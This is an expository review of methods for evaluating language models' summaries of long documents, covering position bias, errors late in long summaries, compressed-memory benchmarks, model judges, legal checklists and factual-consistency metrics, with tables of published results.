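Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude from the drop that the models rely on the paper, but it is equally important that the models kept three quarters of their score without it. They can hardly have memorised these abstracts, since the papers were new. This supports the explanation that much of BART's score with a short input came from predictable style and knowledge of the field.

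The experiment doesn't show whether models have memorised the older abstracts in PubMed and arXiv. To find out, researchers could run the title-only test on old and new papers from the same fields. If a model scored 19 on new papers and 30 on old ones, it would probably have memorised some of the old abstracts. Long passages in its output identical to the published abstract would be stronger evidence, because a model could not guess 30 consecutive words from a title.

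Zhang and colleagues added two other papers with their abstracts to the prompt as examples of the task. This tripled the prompt's length but changed ROUGE-L by only −1.0 to +0.8 points. However, the experiment tests whether a model learns from examples, not whether it uses more of the paper it has to summarise.

Two benchmarks are called AcademicEval, so anyone comparing scores should check which one a paper used. The one in *Thought-Retriever* (2026) has somewhat different tasks from the other. One of these tasks is to summarise several papers at once, and a language model writes the reference summary.

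### Which parts of the source models use

A model that can't have seen the abstract may still neglect parts of the paper. Ravaut and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, for position bias on ten datasets. For each source document, they selected the sentences that together shared the most words with the reference summary and used their average position as the location of the important content. They then correlated this location with the score of the model's summary. A negative correlation means that models scored lower when the important content came later.

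| Correlation with ROUGE-2 | CNN/DM | SAMSum | arXiv | PubMed | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.29 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.32 | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

The CNN/DM results are notable because the articles fit easily into the context windows of all these models. On arXiv, only Mistral-7B had a clear correlation, and the correlations for the other four models tested there were close to zero.

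On the long datasets, truncation may explain part of the correlation. Ravaut and colleagues kept a document if the average position of its important content was within the model's window. If that average is near the end of the window, truncation probably removes some of the content. The missing text would then lower the score, even if the model had no position bias.

Their controlled experiments avoid this problem. They put one relevant document among several irrelevant ones, told the model to summarise only the relevant one, and moved it to different places in the input. Scores dropped noticeably when it was neither first nor last. In another experiment, they kept the first and last of five related news articles and varied the three in between:

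- With the middle articles removed, the models kept 91% to 100% of their average score.
- With random articles in their place, the models kept 78% to 90%.

The second experiment doesn't quite support Ravaut and colleagues' conclusion that models "largely ignore the middle". A model that ignored the middle would do as well with random articles there as with none, but the models clearly did worse with random articles. The loss from removing the middle articles may instead have been small because news reports about the same event repeat each other.

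Ravaut and colleagues also varied the input limit on arXiv and GovReport from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. For most models, all five metrics levelled off or fell beyond about 4,000 tokens. But fine-tuned BART still gained 0.88 ROUGE-1 points on arXiv when the limit rose from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Fine-tuning may teach a model where to find useful content in the later pages, although the models also differ in many other ways.

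#### Faithfulness by position

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, asked whether models also make more mistakes about the middle of a source. They used 100 five-section papers each from arXiv and PubMed, and four multi-document datasets. They used MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, to test whether each section or document supported each summary sentence. On arXiv, PubMed and two of the other datasets, most models were more faithful to the beginning and end than to the middle.

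They then reordered the sections or documents to put the most important one at the beginning, middle or end, and had GPT-4o summarise them again. If position causes the errors, faithfulness should be lowest when the most important part is in the middle.

| Faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries | Original order | Important part first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
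| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

For scientific papers, the order of the sections made almost no difference, and scores were highest with the important section in the middle. MultiNews and Multi-XScience were the only datasets where scores fell when the important content was in the middle. On SummHay, where each source has 100 documents and about 88,000 words, GPT-4o did far better when the important documents came last. Position therefore seems to matter much more for very long collections of documents than for a single paper of 3,000 to 6,000 words.

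MiniCheck isn't accurate enough to settle the question. Wan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones, and it scored 85% on PubMed but only 62% on arXiv and 57% on MultiNews, where guessing would score 50%. The dip in the middle of arXiv papers could partly be due to checker error, for example if MiniCheck makes more mistakes on the technical language of a methods section.

Both studies also tested summarising a source in pieces and merging the results. In the Ravaut study, this helped the open models on scientific papers, but in the other study it made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful on all the datasets. A stronger model probably gains less from shorter inputs and still loses the connections between the pieces.

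All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may not share their position bias. The SciNews comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that longer papers were still harder for the models of early 2026, but it doesn't show which parts of the papers the models missed.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

Where a fact appears in the summary may also affect how well the source supports it. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four small models summarise sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary sentence into single facts, had another model estimate how well the source supports each fact, and averaged the estimates over each fifth of the summary. The table shows the results for two of the models on 8,000-token Wikipedia articles.

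| Support by the source | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Across source lengths, the last fifth of Llama's long summaries was 3.3 to 11.8 points less faithful than the rest. For Mistral, the last fifth ranged from 2.3 points more faithful to 5.5 points less. The drop didn't depend much on the length of the source, but it grew with the length of the summary. On PubMed, Llama's faithfulness score fell below 0.5 at the end of 45-sentence summaries.

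A possible explanation is that the later sentences of any summary are harder to check. They often draw conclusions from several parts of the source, but the method compares each fact with one part at a time, so it can give a correct conclusion a low score. This is unlikely to be the only cause, because scores for the human references in CNN/DM dipped in the middle and recovered at the end. Yang and colleagues found that Llama attended much more to its own earlier sentences when it wrote the last one, while Mistral didn't. An early mistake could then lead to more later, but two models are too few to establish the cause.

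The problem is probably smaller on the standard benchmarks. The long summaries were up to 30% as long as their sources, while an arXiv abstract is about 4% as long as its paper. GovReport is more at risk because its references are about 600 tokens long. Annotators who check only part of a long summary to save time should sample sentences from the whole summary, because the opening may be the most accurate part.

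Summarising the source in pieces reduced these late errors. For 7,000-token sources, the drop in the last fifth fell from 10.3 points to 2.0. Each piece needs only a short summary, so the model never writes for long without returning to the source.

### Summarisation scores in tests of compressed memory

ROUGE scores on long documents remain common in 2026 papers on memory compression. When a transformer processes a source, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in each layer, and it reads them whenever it generates a new token. This KV cache grows with the length of the source and can use a lot of memory. Compression methods delete, merge or round off parts of it. To show that little is lost, researchers run the same model with the full cache and the compressed cache and compare the ROUGE scores.

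Many of these tests use LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. Its summarisation tasks are GovReport, MultiNews and QMSum. In QMSum, a model answers a question about a meeting by writing a short summary. The older SCROLLS collection also includes GovReport and QMSum. LongBench includes SAMSum too, but as a test of learning from examples, so the input is long because it contains other chats and their summaries. Deleting part of the cache may then remove only these examples.

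*DropKV* (2026) reports an average LongBench score of 49.91 for Llama 3.1 8B with the full cache and 45.51 with 5% of it. *KV²* (2026) reports 39.91 for the same model and cache size, so the test conditions probably differed, and the two papers' scores shouldn't be compared directly.

A model can keep about 90% of its score with a twentieth of its memory, but only after reading the whole text. The tests in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), for example, compress the memory after the model has processed the entire source. By then, the vectors of the remaining tokens already contain information from the deleted ones. The test therefore measures how much of the stored information the model needs for writing, not how much of the source it needs to read.

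The average also obscures changes in summary quality. *GRKV* (2026) lists 16 LongBench datasets, whose scores include accuracy, overlap with short answers and ROUGE. If all three summarisation tasks lost 2 ROUGE points, the average would fall by less than 0.4. *DropKV* beats the strongest competing method's average by 0.87 points on Llama, and a 14-point difference on a single retrieval task would be enough to produce that lead.

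#### What an unchanged ROUGE score can hide

If a compressed model gets the same ROUGE score on GovReport as the full model, it may have lost nothing important. The score would also stay the same if the full model had never used the deleted information, if the report repeats that information elsewhere, or if the summary now contains a wrong number in an otherwise matching sentence.

The title-only scores from *AcademicEval* make it possible to correct for one of these problems. LLaMA-3 scored 25.0 with the paper and 18.8 without it, so only 6.2 points depended on the paper. If compression lowered the score to 24.0, the model would seem to have kept 96% of its performance. Of the part that depends on the paper, it would have kept only 84%:

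(24.0 − 18.8) ÷ (25.0 − 18.8) = 0.84

Researchers who test compression on GovReport could do the same by running the model once with only the report's title. This run takes little compute, and without its score for comparison, readers can't tell whether a one-point loss is large or small.

The average score can also stay the same when individual summaries change, for example if 20 summaries lose five points and 20 others gain five. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) therefore compares the full and compressed versions on each example, with the same model, prompt and scoring, and records which correct answers became wrong. Researchers could similarly check each summary for lost facts and new errors.

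A fall in ROUGE is more informative than an unchanged score. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) used GovReport and two question-answering datasets, and found that summarisation suffered most from methods that change the structure of the cache. Summarisation scores can therefore be used to detect damage, perhaps better than questions whose answers are in one place. *KV²* also helped less when the useful information was spread throughout the input, as it is in a long report.

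Tests with a known answer are easier to interpret. *KV²* includes one in which the model has to repeat a single fact hidden in a long, irrelevant document. The paper scores this with ROUGE-2 recall, which works well because the right answer has a fixed wording and a known position. A summary has neither, so several papers report LongBench together with RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks of adjustable length. In *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026), the paper's method scored 37.26 on single-document question answering with the full cache, 36.42 with a quarter of it and 21.01 with less than a hundredth.

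#### Sources with the middle removed

Finally, the way a test shortens long sources can prevent it from detecting position bias. LongBench's original procedure removes the middle of any source that exceeds the model's limit and keeps the beginning and end. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 12,000-token report loses tokens 4,001 to 8,000.

Removing the middle of the report is sensible if the aim is a good score, because introductions and conclusions contain much of the important content. But a model that would have ignored the 4,000 removed tokens then gets the same input as one that would have used them well, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. For the same reason, it can't show whether compression has damaged the model's memory of the middle.

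Removing the middle of sources that exceed the input limit doesn't affect sources that fit. Most GovReport documents are well within the limits of current models, but some researchers set a lower limit to save memory. They should report how many sources they shortened and give separate scores for the complete ones. To test whether a model uses the middle of a source, they need to leave it in and compare the summaries with those the model writes when only the middle is missing.

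## Scoring long-document summaries without ROUGE

Researchers increasingly use a language model, known as a model judge, to check the content of a summary. A judge can accept a paraphrased finding and reject one whose meaning has been reversed, which ROUGE can't do. But judges make mistakes, and a judge that has to read the long source can miss the same passages as the models it grades.

### Checking key points from the reference

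Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, tested 59 language models on seven types of long-context task. For summarisation, they used novels, typically about 154,000 tokens long, and sets of legal documents, typically about 90,000. The novels have altered names, which makes it harder for a model to recall a famous plot. GPT-4o graded each summary as follows:

1. It split the reference summary into key points, each a single claim.
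2. It checked which key points the system's summary supports. Their share is the recall.
3. It checked which sentences of the system's summary the reference supports. Their share is the precision.
4. It rated fluency as 1, or as 0 if the summary was incoherent, incomplete or repetitive.

The final score is the F1 of precision and recall, multiplied by the fluency rating. Suppose a summary supports 6 of the reference's 10 key points, and the reference supports 6 of the summary's 8 sentences. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The final score is 67 out of 100 if the summary is fluent and 0 if it isn't.

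Yen and colleagues gave the same models different amounts of each document, cutting it off at the end. These are some of the results for novels:

| Model | ROUGE-L, 8K input | ROUGE-L, 128K input | Judged score, 8K | Judged score, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.9 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 16.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

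As the input limit rose, GPT-4o's ROUGE-L varied by no more than 2 points, while its judged score more than doubled. The model and documents were the same at every limit, but the model received about 5% of a typical novel at 8K and about 83% at 128K. A summary based on the opening chapters can't include the ending, so we would expect a model that uses the added text to improve a lot. However, a model can summarise a plot by listing events one by one, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-4o combined distant passages.

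ROUGE-L also hardly separated strong models from weak ones. At 128K tokens, the one-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 0.6 ROUGE-L points below GPT-4o, but its judged score was less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. Part of the gap in judged scores may come from fluency, because a summary with a fluency rating of 0 gets no credit for correct content. A paper that uses this method should report recall, precision and fluency separately.

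Yen and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.76 for recall and 0.91 for precision on the novels, and 0.72 and 0.83 on the legal documents. Most disagreements involved partly supported points, for example when a summary left out the name of a government department. GPT-4o was usually more lenient about such details.

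The sample was small, with five key points from each of ten summaries per dataset. With 50 judgements, a kappa of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.9. The summaries also came from two fairly strong models, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4o judges weak summaries.

GPT-4o also graded its own summaries and may have favoured them. A constant bias can't explain why its score rose with the input limit, but it could distort a comparison with Gemini.

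The judge in this method compares the summary with the reference, without seeing the source. Comparing two short texts is much easier, but the score still depends on the quality of the reference. If the reference leaves out an important event, a summary that includes it gets a lower precision score. Researchers could rescore existing arXiv summaries this way, but they would first have to remove the unreadable references, or the judge would extract key points from broken sentences.

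### Grading the whole summary

A judge can also read the source and grade the summary. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMLDSum-LLM* for the test documents in a benchmark they published in July 2026. The full benchmark, including training documents, has 5,149 documents with text and images. GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, accuracy, conciseness, coherence and overall quality. Separately, GPT-4o split the summaries and references into single claims and calculated an F1 from the matches, much as in HELMET.

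The table compares the shortest documents, of about 4K tokens, with the longest, of about 64K. ROUGE-L and claim F1 are percentages.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Claim F1 | GPT-4o's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37 → 29 | 89 → 85 | 4.78 → 4.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 → 27 | 80 → 72 | 4.51 → 4.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33 → 30 | 85 → 74 | 4.84 → 4.72 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 40 → 34 | 85 → 75 | 4.83 → 4.58 |
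| Qwen-VL-Max | 37 → 23 | 82 → 67 | 4.88 → 4.66 |

ROUGE-L fell with document length, while GPT-4o's grades stayed fairly stable. ROUGE may exaggerate the decline. A longer document offers more reasonable choices of content, so two good summaries of it will share fewer words. Alternatively, GPT-4o may fail to detect that a summary omits a fact from a 64K document. Its grades are also so close to 5 that they leave little room to separate good summaries from very good ones.

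The claim F1 scores suggest that both are partly right. GPT-5's ROUGE-L fell by more than a fifth, but its claim F1 fell by only 4 points, so most of its content still matched. Qwen-VL-Max's claim F1 fell by 15 points, but its grade fell by only 0.22.

This experiment measures the effect of length less cleanly than HELMET does, because each length group contains different documents. The long ones may cover harder subjects or have different kinds of references. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, in Chinese, by summarising each document in parts and merging the results. Both ROUGE and the claim F1 therefore partly measure how closely a model's choices resemble Gemini's. Human annotators did rate a sample of the references 4.7 out of 5.

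Grades also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4's summaries averaged 4.52 from GPT-4o and 3.58 from GPT-5, so a grade is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it. The two judges ranked the models similarly for overall quality, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation for accuracy was only 0.70, which is a concern for anyone replacing ROUGE to catch factual errors.

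Zhang and colleagues used ROUGE as part of the reward when training their own 8-billion-parameter model. On the benchmark's longest documents, this model beat GPT-5 by 11 points on ROUGE-L (40 to 29), but it scored lower on claim F1 (79 to 85) and on GPT-4o's overall grade (4.40 to 4.76).

### Checklists for legal cases

With a checklist, researchers decide in advance what a summary should contain. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, January 2026) uses a 26-item checklist for American civil rights lawsuits, with items such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. The documents in a single case often total more than 100,000 tokens and sometimes more than a million. Legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website, spend one to four hours on each reference summary.

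The scoring has five steps:

1. A judge extracts the value or values of each item from the reference, along with the supporting text, and does the same for the system's summary.
2. It compares the two. An item with a single value scores 1 if the values are equal, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 if they differ. If an item has several values, the judge looks for a match for each.
3. A program pools the values from all items and calculates precision, recall and F1.
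4. The judge extracts any facts that the checklist doesn't cover from both summaries, and the program calculates a second F1 from these.
5. The judge rates how closely the style of the summary resembles that of the reference.

Here is an invented case with five of the items:

| Item | Reference | System's summary | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 | 1 |
| Judge | Ana Ruiz | Ruiz | 0.5 |
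| Remedies sought | injunction; damages | injunction | 1 |
| Court rulings | motion to dismiss denied; class certified; injunction granted | motion to dismiss granted; injunction granted | 1 |
| Settlement terms | city will retrain its officers | none | 0 |

The reference has 8 values, the summary has 5, and the matches add up to 3.5. Precision is 3.5/5 = 0.70, recall is 3.5/8 = 0.44 and F1 is 0.54. If the summary had said the motion to dismiss was "denied" instead of "granted", F1 would be 0.69. That one-word error lowers F1 by 0.15 but barely affects ROUGE.

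The overall score combines the three parts:

0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist F1 + r × F1 for other facts] + 0.1 × style

Here r is the share of the reference's text that the checklist doesn't cover, 11% on average. If the invented summary scored 10 for other facts and 70 for style, its overall score would be 51.

#### What the models left out

Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 cases, 20 each at about 32K, 64K, 128K, 256K and 512K tokens. They chose 83 of the cases from 2025 to reduce the risk of contamination. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best checklist F1, at 59.1, with a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3.

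For ten of the 12 models, precision was about ten points or more above recall, so omissions were a bigger problem than inventions. Measuring inventions by precision also overstates them, since a value missing from the reference may still be true. The size of the difference is less clear because the paper gives conflicting figures. For the median checklist item, Gemini's summaries had unmatched extra content in 26.5% of cases according to the text, but 59% according to a chart caption.

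Overall scores fell by 4 to 11 points between the shortest and longest cases for the three models with million-token windows. These are the checklist results for two of them and for GPT-5, whose window is 400,000 tokens:

| 32K → 512K cases | Precision | Recall | Words in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 68 | 64 → 48 | 405 → 560 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61 → 62 | 58 → 40 | 584 → 767 |
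| GPT-5 | 47 → 63 | 63 → 51 | 960 → 840 |
| Human reference | – | – | 470 → 1,339 |

Recall fell while precision held steady or rose, so the models were leaving more out of the long cases but not making more up. The human summaries nearly tripled in length, however, while the models' summaries didn't. On the longest cases, Gemini wrote 42% as many words as the experts. A summary that short can hardly contain everything in the reference, even if the model has understood the whole case. Part of the decline in recall may therefore come from the models' tendency to write short summaries, and asking for 1,300 words would be a simple test of this.

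GPT-5's results support this explanation. Its overall score rose slightly with case length, from 50.4 to 53.0, which made it the best model on the longest cases. On the short cases, it wrote twice as many words as the experts and lost precision.

The models did best on items with a single value, such as the filing date, where Gemini's average match was 0.97. On the three weakest settlement items, it averaged 0.12 or less. Settlements usually appear near the end of the documents, so position bias might have contributed to the low scores, but only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms. Models with smaller context windows were at a further disadvantage because the researchers cut the end of each document to shorten the input.

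Dou and colleagues also had models go through a case in chunks of 16K tokens and fill in the checklist as they went. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top five models' summaries. So the information missing from the summaries was in the documents, and models could find it when they searched for one item at a time. However, this doesn't directly compare reading ability, because a summary has a length limit and a checklist doesn't.

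#### How reliable the scoring is

Four annotators spent 160 hours producing judgements to test the scoring. GPT-5 scored 72.2 for agreement with the annotators when extracting checklist items from the expert summaries, and GPT-oss 20B, a much smaller open model, scored 69.2. The annotators scored 83.6 for agreement with one another. The comparison favours GPT-5 because the annotators started from its extractions and corrected them.

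Style ratings were much less reliable. The best judge had a kappa of only 0.16 with the human ratings, which is little better than chance. Style makes up a tenth of the total score, but a lead of one or two points could still come entirely from style.

All of this requires an expert summary, which most documents don't have, so Dou and colleagues also tried filling in the checklist directly from the case documents. Given a whole case at once, GPT-4.1 scored 46.9, compared with 72.2 for GPT-5 using the expert summaries. They also built an agent that can list, search and read the documents piece by piece. With a small open model, it scored 43.5 and used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1.

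The drop from 72.2 to 46.9 probably overstates the difficulty of reading the documents. The correct answers came from the expert summaries, so a model lost points for finding a real ruling that the expert had left out. Even so, a judge that reads 500,000 tokens has much the same task as the model it grades.

### Comparing a summary with its source

Factual-consistency metrics check whether the source supports a summary, and they don't need a reference. Most can't process a long document at once, so researchers first retrieve the relevant passages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common procedure:

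1. Convert every sentence of the summary and the source into a vector.
2. For each summary sentence, find the K source sentences with the most similar vectors.
3. Add the w sentences before and after each of them, to form K snippets.
4. Score the summary sentence against each snippet and keep the highest score.
5. Average these scores over the whole summary.

If the best scores for three sentences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the summary gets 0.70. The 0.4 might indicate an error, but it might also come from the scoring procedure. Suppose a summary of a clinical trial contains the sentence "the drug reduced pain, but only in patients under 60". The paper reports the pain result on page 5 and the age difference on page 11. A snippet from either page supports only half of the sentence, so a correct sentence gets a low score. The metric therefore penalises a model for combining distant parts of the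 source, which long-context modelling requires.

#### The stress test

A good metric should give the same score to two summaries with the same meaning. To test whether metrics do this, Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways: paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, rephrasing statements as equivalent negations, shortening the summary, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source. The sources were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers.

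All six metrics changed their scores in response to at least some of the edits:

- **BARTScore**, which estimates how likely a model would be to write the summary given the source, fell after nearly every edit to the legal summaries but was fairly stable elsewhere.
- **AlignScore** fell sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing, shortening or negation.
- **UniEval** was sensitive to most edits and failed on equivalent negations in all three collections.
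- **SummaC**, in two versions, changed moderately, mainly after shortening and negation.
- **MiniCheck** was the most stable, but it also had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts.

These failures can make differences in style between two systems look like differences in factual consistency. If one model writes "the court rejected the appeal" and another writes "the court did not allow the appeal", a metric may rate the second as less accurate.

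Some changes in score are legitimate, though. The procedure averages over sentences, so adding a sentence copied from the source should raise the score of an imperfect summary. If ten sentences average 0.70 and the added sentence scores 1, the average rises to 0.73. Shortening a summary can also change the average by removing its best- or worst-supported sentences.

The stress test also doesn't show whether a metric is accurate, since one that gave every summary 0.9 would pass perfectly. The edits added no deliberate errors, so the results don't show how many errors MiniCheck would find. MiniCheck reached only 62% on arXiv when Wan and colleagues compared it with human verdicts, which is a reason to be cautious.

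The metrics were also less reliable for sentences that resemble many parts of the source. A sentence such as "the method improves results across all the experiments" has partial evidence in many places, and retrieval finds only some of it. Longer snippets helped in some fields, but no metric was consistently reliable. Mujahid and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

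#### Better use of structure, and false alarms

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, tried to improve these metrics by using the structure of the text. They found that errors were more common in complex sentences. Their method divides long texts at discourse boundaries instead of arbitrary points, and uses the structure again to combine the sentence scores. This improved several existing metrics on long documents. It makes sense to keep a claim together with its qualification, but the method won't help much if they are in different chapters.

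A second paper by Zhong and Litman, *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (2025), compared evaluation systems on four long-document datasets. The advanced systems found more of the errors in summaries by older models, but they also flagged correct statements and struggled to identify errors in detail. Continuous scores were more reliable for assessing the evaluation systems than binary labels of consistent or inconsistent.

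False alarms matter more as summaries improve. Suppose a checker finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct sentences:

| Per 1,000 sentences | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 contain errors | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 contain errors | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The checker is the same in both rows, but most of its warnings about the better summaries are wrong. A checker that worked well on BART's summaries may therefore help little with current models' summaries, so researchers should validate it on summaries like the ones they want to grade.

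### Novels of up to 128K tokens

Wei, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *CNNSum* from Chinese novels. Its sources are much longer than arXiv's, but it still uses ROUGE. It has 695 samples in four groups of about 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens. To avoid contamination, they had a language model summarise chapters from each of 103 books and removed the 27 that it recognised.

Language models wrote a synopsis of each chapter, and human annotators chose the important events and combined them in their own words. Where synopses conflicted, annotators had a model find the original passage, then made the correction themselves. This is a practical way to produce references for texts few people have time to read in full, but an event missing from the synopses will probably be missing from the reference too.

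Wei and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-L and, for the commercial models, BERTScore. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ROUGE-L fell from 19.3 on the shortest group to 14.6 on the longest, while its BERTScore was 65.1 on both. Moonshot-v1, which had the best ROUGE-L in the shortest group, fell from 22.4 to 15.2 on ROUGE-L and from 67.6 to 64.4 on BERTScore. These scores don't show whether the summaries of longer excerpts were worse or just harder to match. Wei and colleagues also concluded that simple automatic metrics were limited, and inspected the outputs by hand. They found, for example, that GPT-4o added a lot of commentary, which made its summaries vague.

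The prompt can affect scores more than input length does. On the 16K group, Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 12.4 with one prompt and 18.5 with another, and the main difference was whether the instruction came before or after the novel. This gap is larger than Gemini's decline from 16K to 128K. Comparisons across input lengths should therefore keep the prompt fixed, and preferably repeat the whole test with a second prompt.

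*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2025), another benchmark built on novels, reports that none of the models tested remained stable beyond 64K tokens. Ten average arXiv papers add up to about 64K tokens, so a model could handle every paper of normal length in the standard datasets and still fail on a novel.

The newest models in CNNSum date from 2024, those in HELMET from early 2025, and the strongest models in GAVEL and MMLDSum from 2025. Their scores can't be carried over to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, but researchers can apply the same methods to any new model.

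### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost per summary | Needs a reference? | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Almost nothing | Yes | Shared words | Misses paraphrases and reversed findings |
| Key points, as in HELMET | A few short calls to a judge | Yes | Missing key points, unsupported sentences | Penalises true content that the reference omits |
| Overall grade, as in MMLDSum | A call that includes the whole source | No | Clear differences in quality | Depends on the judge; may overlook omissions in long sources |
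| Checklist from a reference, as in GAVEL | Several short calls, after experts design the checklist | Yes | Which kinds of information are missing or wrong | Works for one type of document; judge can extract or match values wrongly |
| Checklist from the source | Many calls, often millions of tokens | No | Missing information, without an expert summary | Judge has to find facts in the long source |
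| Consistency metric with retrieval | Low to moderate | No | Claims that the source doesn't support | Sensitive to wording; misses evidence spread over several passages; doesn't detect omissions |

No method in the table covers everything. A summary consisting of one correct sentence can get a perfect consistency score, although it omits nearly the whole document. A key-point score would reveal the omissions, but it can't distinguish an invented claim from a true one that the reference leaves out. Using both methods requires few resources, and each covers most of the other's gaps. For a paper about long inputs, key-point recall is especially useful if the researchers also record where each point appears in the source, because they can then report recall for the beginning, middle and end.

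A judge that reads the source needs a test of its own. If it neglects the middle of a document, it won't notice that a summary leaves the middle out, and a system with the same weakness will get a good grade. Researchers can check for this with deliberate errors:

1. Take summaries that people have verified against the source.
2. In each copy, reverse or delete one fact, and record whether it came from the first, middle or last third of the source.
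3. Count how often the judge lowers its score.
4. Repeat the test with only the relevant passage instead of the whole source.
5. Add harmless paraphrases, to measure false alarms.

Suppose the judge, given the full source, catches 90 of 100 errors from the first third, 60 of 100 from the middle and 85 of 100 from the last. Given only the relevant passage, it catches about 90 from each. The errors are therefore about equally easy to spot, and the judge misses more from the middle because the source is long. Its grades can't be used to show that a new model reads the middle well, but it could still check claims one at a time against short passages.
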